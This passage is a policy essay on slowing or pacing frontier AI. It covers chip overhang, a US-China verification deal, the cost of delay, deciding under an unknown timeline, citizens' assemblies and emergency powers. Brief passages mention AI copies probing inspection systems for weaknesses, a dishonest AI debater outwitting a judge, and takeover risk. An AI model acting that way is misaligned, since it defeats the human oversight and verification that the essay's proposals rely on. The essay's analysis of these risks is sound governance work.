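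Supporters of pacing reply that a country can slow down at home and also restrain its rivals. Amodei wants to keep the limits on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Racing would leave only a couple of months for safety work, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty.

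Including China removes the most important outsider, but if the deal later broke down, China would be in a much stronger position than it is now. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that published algorithms would let Chinese developers catch up, and that the deal would let China nearly close the gap in computing power. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. Someone who fears Chinese dominance more than misaligned AI could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

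### Chips that pile up

A halt in training does not stop factories from making chips. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows threefold a year, slightly less than its recent pace, and every developer stops training new models for two years. When they start again, they will have nine times as much computing power (3 × 3). If they use the same share of it as before, the first new run can be nine times as large as the last one before the halt.

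Without the halt, developers would have reached the same scale by the same date, so the extra chips do not make AI arrive sooner. But after one year, developers might have trained a model with three times the computing power, which people could have studied before anyone went further. The halt removes that intermediate step. The jump is larger if researchers keep improving algorithms during the halt. If better algorithms also tripled what each chip could achieve every year, the first run after the halt would be equivalent to one with 81 times the computing power.

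OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2023. Altman thought that starting takeoff early would make it slower, and therefore safer, because fewer unused chips would have built up. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three later. Another reader thought that time was ten times as valuable for alignment research during takeoff as before it. If both guesses were right, an early pause would do more harm than good.

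The argument against a pause rests only on guesses, and it is weaker now than it was in 2023. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, and compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

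Governments could also avoid the jump by limiting chip production and new data centres during the halt. If hardware stopped growing, the first training run after the halt would be no larger than the last one before it. If hardware grew 1.5-fold a year, the first run after a two-year halt could be 2.25 times as large. Limiting chips may be easier than limiting software, because the chip supply chain depends on a few specialised companies.

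Alternatively, governments could let the chips accumulate but cap the size of each training run when work resumed. If the cap doubled every six months, developers would need about 19 months to reach the ninefold level. Their hardware would meanwhile keep growing threefold a year, so the cap, rising fourfold a year, would take more than seven years to catch up. Inspectors would have to enforce the cap throughout, against companies with many chips they could not fully use.

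Plan A would allow a much larger build-up of computing power. Forethought calculates that the total would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take about two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. If a shortage of computing power is all that prevents an explosion today, Plan A would remove that obstacle.

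Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite arrangement, where governments freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres and factories. But a secret project can copy an algorithm far more easily than a data centre, and software may be the more dangerous way to improve AI. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but its argument for starting with the more reversible one is persuasive, particularly since nobody yet knows how well inspections would work.

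### Catching cheats

Plan A relies on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

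China would have to act very quickly. Three days spent confirming a violation would use up less than 1% of an explosion that takes a year, but about a fifth of one that takes two weeks. During that time the cheat could copy its new model and algorithms to somewhere safe. It could also use millions of AI copies to search for weaknesses in the inspection system, so Forethought wants developers everywhere to train their models to refuse such work.

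Forethought's greatest concern is that a government might catch the other country cheating and do nothing. Carrying out the threat would destroy both countries' data centres, and probably their chip factories and much of their robot industry, while the cheat kept whatever it had already learned. The government might therefore prefer to join the race. Having AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval might make the threat more credible, but the plan is meant to keep people in control, and a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

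A smaller agreement would need less demanding inspections. Evaluators inside companies, such as those Anthropic has begun to work with, could check whether a developer was keeping to a domestic limit. Two governments that had agreed only to share accident reports would lose little if one of them broke the agreement. Chan and co-authors want countries to develop the tools for verifying a pacing agreement before they need one. This seems the most useful step whatever happens, because a government can't sign a deal that depends on inspections nobody yet knows how to carry out.

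### The cost of delay

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths, 400 times as many. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the probability of such a disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who shares Irving's view that the odds of disaster are about even could accept ten years of delay in return for a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Someone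 who puts the total risk at one in a thousand should reject even one year, because no delay could reduce the risk by enough.

This calculation probably overstates the harm of delay, since new drugs would still need years of trials. It also leaves out future generations and the risk that delay hands the lead to a dictatorship. Some slowdowns would delay only some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let people keep using today's safe AI. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's announcement, as quoted by one reader, the world economy would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s even under Plan A. That forecast is extremely speculative, but if it were even roughly right, people would give up much less by waiting than the word "pause" suggests.

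The reduction in risk is harder to estimate than the lives lost, and it depends on what people do with the time. If companies spent a two-year halt preparing larger training runs, the sick would have waited longer for treatments without any reduction in risk.

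## How should decisions be made when nobody knows how long the window is?

People making decisions about AI now do not know how long the critical window will last, so they risk one of two mistakes. If they decide quickly and the window turns out to be long, they will have made avoidable errors and excluded people they had time to include. If the window turns out to be short, events may settle the matter while they are still deliberating.

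### Comparing the two mistakes

The table gives each mistake an invented figure for the harm it would do. It also includes a third option, a prepared procedure, meaning rules that people agree on beforehand and officials can apply quickly.

| | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Decide fast | 0 | 20 |
| Deliberate | 80 | 0 |
| Follow a prepared procedure | 10 | 10 |

Let p be the chance that the window is short. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) from deciding fast and 80p from deliberating. These are equal when p is 20%, so deciding fast is better when p is higher, even if a long window is still much more likely. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

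The prepared procedure has a loss of 10 however long the window is, because preparation takes effort and the rules will never fit events perfectly. It is the best of the three options when p is between 12.5% and 50%. Below that range, deliberation has a lower expected loss, at 80p, and above it a fast decision does, at 20(1 − p). At 30%, for example, the expected loss is 24 for deliberation, 14 for a fast decision and 10 for the procedure. If preparation took so much effort that the procedure's loss exceeded 16, it would never be the best choice.

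These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Nobody can measure lost legitimacy and loss of control over AI on the same scale, and people disagree about how much harm each would do as much as about the probability. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" beside those of too little, and sees little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time. The LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite side in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably end the boom, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

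Suppose the fast decision is to pause AI development. If an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to pause in time does 99, pausing is better whenever the chance of a short window is above 1%. If the harms are 80 and 20 instead, pausing is better only when that chance is above 80%. So two people who both put the chance at 30% could disagree about whether to pause because they weigh the harms differently. A pause seems unlikely to end AI progress permanently, because companies would still have their chips and know their methods, but a fall in investment could slow progress for years.

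The harm from a fast decision also depends on who makes it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes choices in private, without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Decision-makers would lose more legitimacy by going against a majority than by acting on a question most people had no opinion about.

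### Planning for the shortest case

Some people deal with the uncertainty by planning as if the window were short, because they think their help would matter most in that case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests this idea by comparing how much good a given effort would do if AI took over AI research completely by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison sets aside how likely each case is.

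Two reasons to focus on the 2027 case are that few people are preparing for it and that an AI takeover is more likely in it. But a later date gives people time to gather resources and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that growth continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would at least double and might grow almost sixfold.

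Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two contributors to the note separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, and both rated it highest in the 2035 case. One put it 29% above the 2027 case and the other 54%. They worried more about a few people seizing power if AI came early, and about authoritarian governments if it came late. On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

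Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time. For people working on other problems, such as preventing coups, it tentatively recommends planning for dates as late as 2045.

The estimates are guesses, and according to the note, repeating the exercise on another day could have put the 2027 case first. Probability matters too, so someone who now thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should give work on the 2027 case twice the weight, which would more than cancel the later date's advantage.

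Even so, the note is a good reason to doubt that everyone should plan for the shortest case, since different people can prepare for different dates. Some slow work also has to begin before anyone knows which case is real. A programme that introduces students to AI safety would achieve little by 2027 but could be valuable by 2035. The note is about how people use their own time and money. A badly chosen research project does far less harm than unnecessary emergency powers, so "plan for the shortest case" is a weaker rule for governments than for researchers.

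### Answers that may come too late

The choice would be easier if better evidence were certain to arrive in time, but Irving argued in October 2026 that it probably won't. The 50% estimate of extinction is meant as a rough figure. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that Irving doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course.

Irving explained part of the reason on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The evidence for today's safety methods comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways, so people can usually tell when a model's work is bad. Nobody knows whether the same methods will work on models that their supervisors no longer understand. At Google DeepMind, Irving helped train a model called Sparrow, which learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

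Companies hope that AI systems can help supervise one another, for instance by debating in front of a human judge. OpenAI tried this with people debating physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving knows of no good solution, and today's models debate too poorly to show whether superintelligent ones would have the same problem.

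According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for an international response. Scientific agreement usually takes even longer. Cotra (2026) notes in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. Cotra still values the strict standards that make science slow, because they let people with very different starting assumptions agree on some facts.

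In the example with a 30% chance of a short window, someone who learned the window's length in advance could avoid both mistakes. But if the answer comes only after a short window has closed, waiting for it leads to the same average loss as deliberating, which is 24, compared with 14 for a fast decision.

Irving concludes that AI development should slow down now. Irving's argument is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show which action to take. Someone who fears a Chinese victory could use the same uncertainty to argue for going faster. Irving also has to show that a mistaken pause would do less harm than a mistaken race, which is what Grace and wolajacy disagree about. Some open questions will be settled, though. METR needed only eleven weeks inside Anthropic to change many people's forecasts, so it makes sense to keep measuring while acting.

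Irving also told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they all agreed to. A group that small could act very quickly, but the public would have no say unless it had already helped set the rules.

### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that people can act fast in an emergency without giving up thinking, because they can think beforehand and practise until the right response becomes a habit. Someone who has learned CPR doesn't have to work out the steps while a stranger is dying. Scarry's other examples include Swiss fallout shelters and agreements between Canadian communities to help each other in a disaster. Her main objection is to nuclear weapons, which allow a president to start a war without the vote in Congress that the US Constitution requires.

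Resuscitation is easier to practise than a response to an AI emergency, which may look quite different from the one people prepared for. Rules for AI therefore can't prescribe every step, but they can establish who may act, what those people may do and for how long.

According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, citizens' assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to finding out why an AI system has malfunctioned, which takes specialised knowledge and often has to happen quickly. In an emergency, the paper suggests, officials should act at once, but within limits that an assembly has helped to set. Afterwards, an assembly can judge whether they acted legitimately.

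Suppose Congress passed a law that let a named official stop a model's training for 30 days if independent evaluators reported that it had crossed an agreed danger threshold. The official could not take control of the company, give the model to the army or choose the values of the model's successor. The order would lapse unless Congress renewed it, and an assembly would later review what the official had done. Decisions that nobody could reverse, such as permanently handing part of the government to AI, would need much wider consent, however urgent they seemed.

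The threshold for acting would be the hardest part to write. An official who waits to be 90% sure of the danger is treating a needless halt as nine times as bad as a missed emergency. With the figures in the table, a 20% chance would be enough to justify a halt. But acting on a 20% chance means that most alarms will be false, and the public may lose patience with them.

Companies may be even more reluctant to act on doubtful evidence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, considers this a weakness of promises to pause once certain conditions are met. Irving would rather have one company pause first, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. The company would still have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, but its own training would already be on hold. The plan also limits the harm from a mistake, since a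 pause that achieved nothing would end.

### Landemore's assembly

In a September 2026 essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, proposed a citizens' assembly through which the public would help set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

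Like Katzke and Futerman, the essay treats the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters would rather catch a stag together, and they settle for a hare only when they don't trust each other to help. If this is right, companies and countries don't need a world government to force them to slow down, but each needs good reason to believe that the others are slowing down too.

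Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness everyone trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies bring in these evaluators and set the danger thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results.

An independent assembly could be more credible, but its members would need inspectors to find out whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. Governments would have to trust both the inspectors and the way the members were chosen. An assembly seems better suited to deciding what pace is acceptable than to checking whether anyone is exceeding it.

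A global assembly would also take time to organise. A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed a process in three stages that would produce something useful even if the window turned out to be short:

1. AI chatbots ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Within months, this produces a first draft of a global constitution for AI.
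2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI helping to run the discussions.
3. Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The process leaves a draft if time runs out after the first stage, and slower, more careful deliberation can correct that draft if there is more time. This suits an unknown window better than a single large assembly whose results arrive only at the end. But an early draft could influence everything that follows, particularly if companies have already built it into their models.

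### How much time can AI save?

AI can collect opinions fast. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. The participants didn't discuss anything with one another, so this was closer to a survey than to deliberation. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. That shows large discussions are possible, but the subject was much narrower than the future of AI.

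Reading the answers is another slow job that AI can speed up. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. AI can also translate between participants and explain technical documents to them during a discussion.

These tools do much less to speed up the part where people listen to each other and change their minds. Weinberg warns that a government could process 50,000 responses in 48 hours and get a tidy report without the careful review that helps people understand each other's reasons. Summaries also tend to drop unusual views and overstate how much people agree. If 200 of 10,000 people worry about how a transit plan will affect one immigrant neighbourhood, their concern may end up under a vague heading such as "community impact".

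The models have biases of their own. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. The companies that own the models also have a stake in the result. Using several models would leave a record of where they disagreed, but a few companies would still control all of them.

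Organisers could reduce these problems by showing participants how the AI had classified their answers and letting them correct it. Weinberg thinks the larger obstacle is that few public bodies have staff who can assess the tools they buy, and there is no international standard for those tools. AI might cut weeks from a consultation, but a government that wanted to use it in an emergency would have to hire such staff and test the tools first.

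### Powers that outlast the emergency

Temporary powers often don't end when they are supposed to. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years. Just before it ended, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. These were originally due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

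The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone only until Congress had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months, and later extensions would need majorities rising from 60% to 80%. The powers would end by default, so opponents would not have to win a vote to end them.

AI is a difficult case for such a rule, because the danger may not pass. If researchers still couldn't align a model after six months, a little over a fifth of Congress could end the halt on training. An emergency order should therefore serve only to give Congress time to pass an ordinary law. Ackerman's rule also wouldn't stop a company or government from doing something irreversible in the first few weeks, so the limits on what officials may do matter more than the expiry date.

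### Who would have to listen?

An assembly could reach a careful decision that no developer obeys. Landemore admits that a global AI constitution would not bind anyone the way a treaty does. It would work more like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. If the window is short, a constitution that gained influence that slowly would come far too late.

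In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), but the Trump administration has still rejected a slowdown. An assembly might add well-informed reasons to what the polls show, but the administration could ignore those too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* examines online participation in the Obama administration and in Singapore, and warns that it can attract people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to it.

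Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one, according to an article published by Democracy Without Borders. But formal authority might not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. An assembly at OpenAI would also have no power over Anthropic or Google.

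A legislature could do more by promising, before an assembly meets, to vote on the assembly's recommendations within a fixed time. Elected representatives, who can make rules for every company in the country, would still make the final decision. They could reject the recommendations, but they would have to do so in public. Foreign developers would still be outside their jurisdiction, so the assembly's preferred pace could apply worldwide only if other governments adopted it too.
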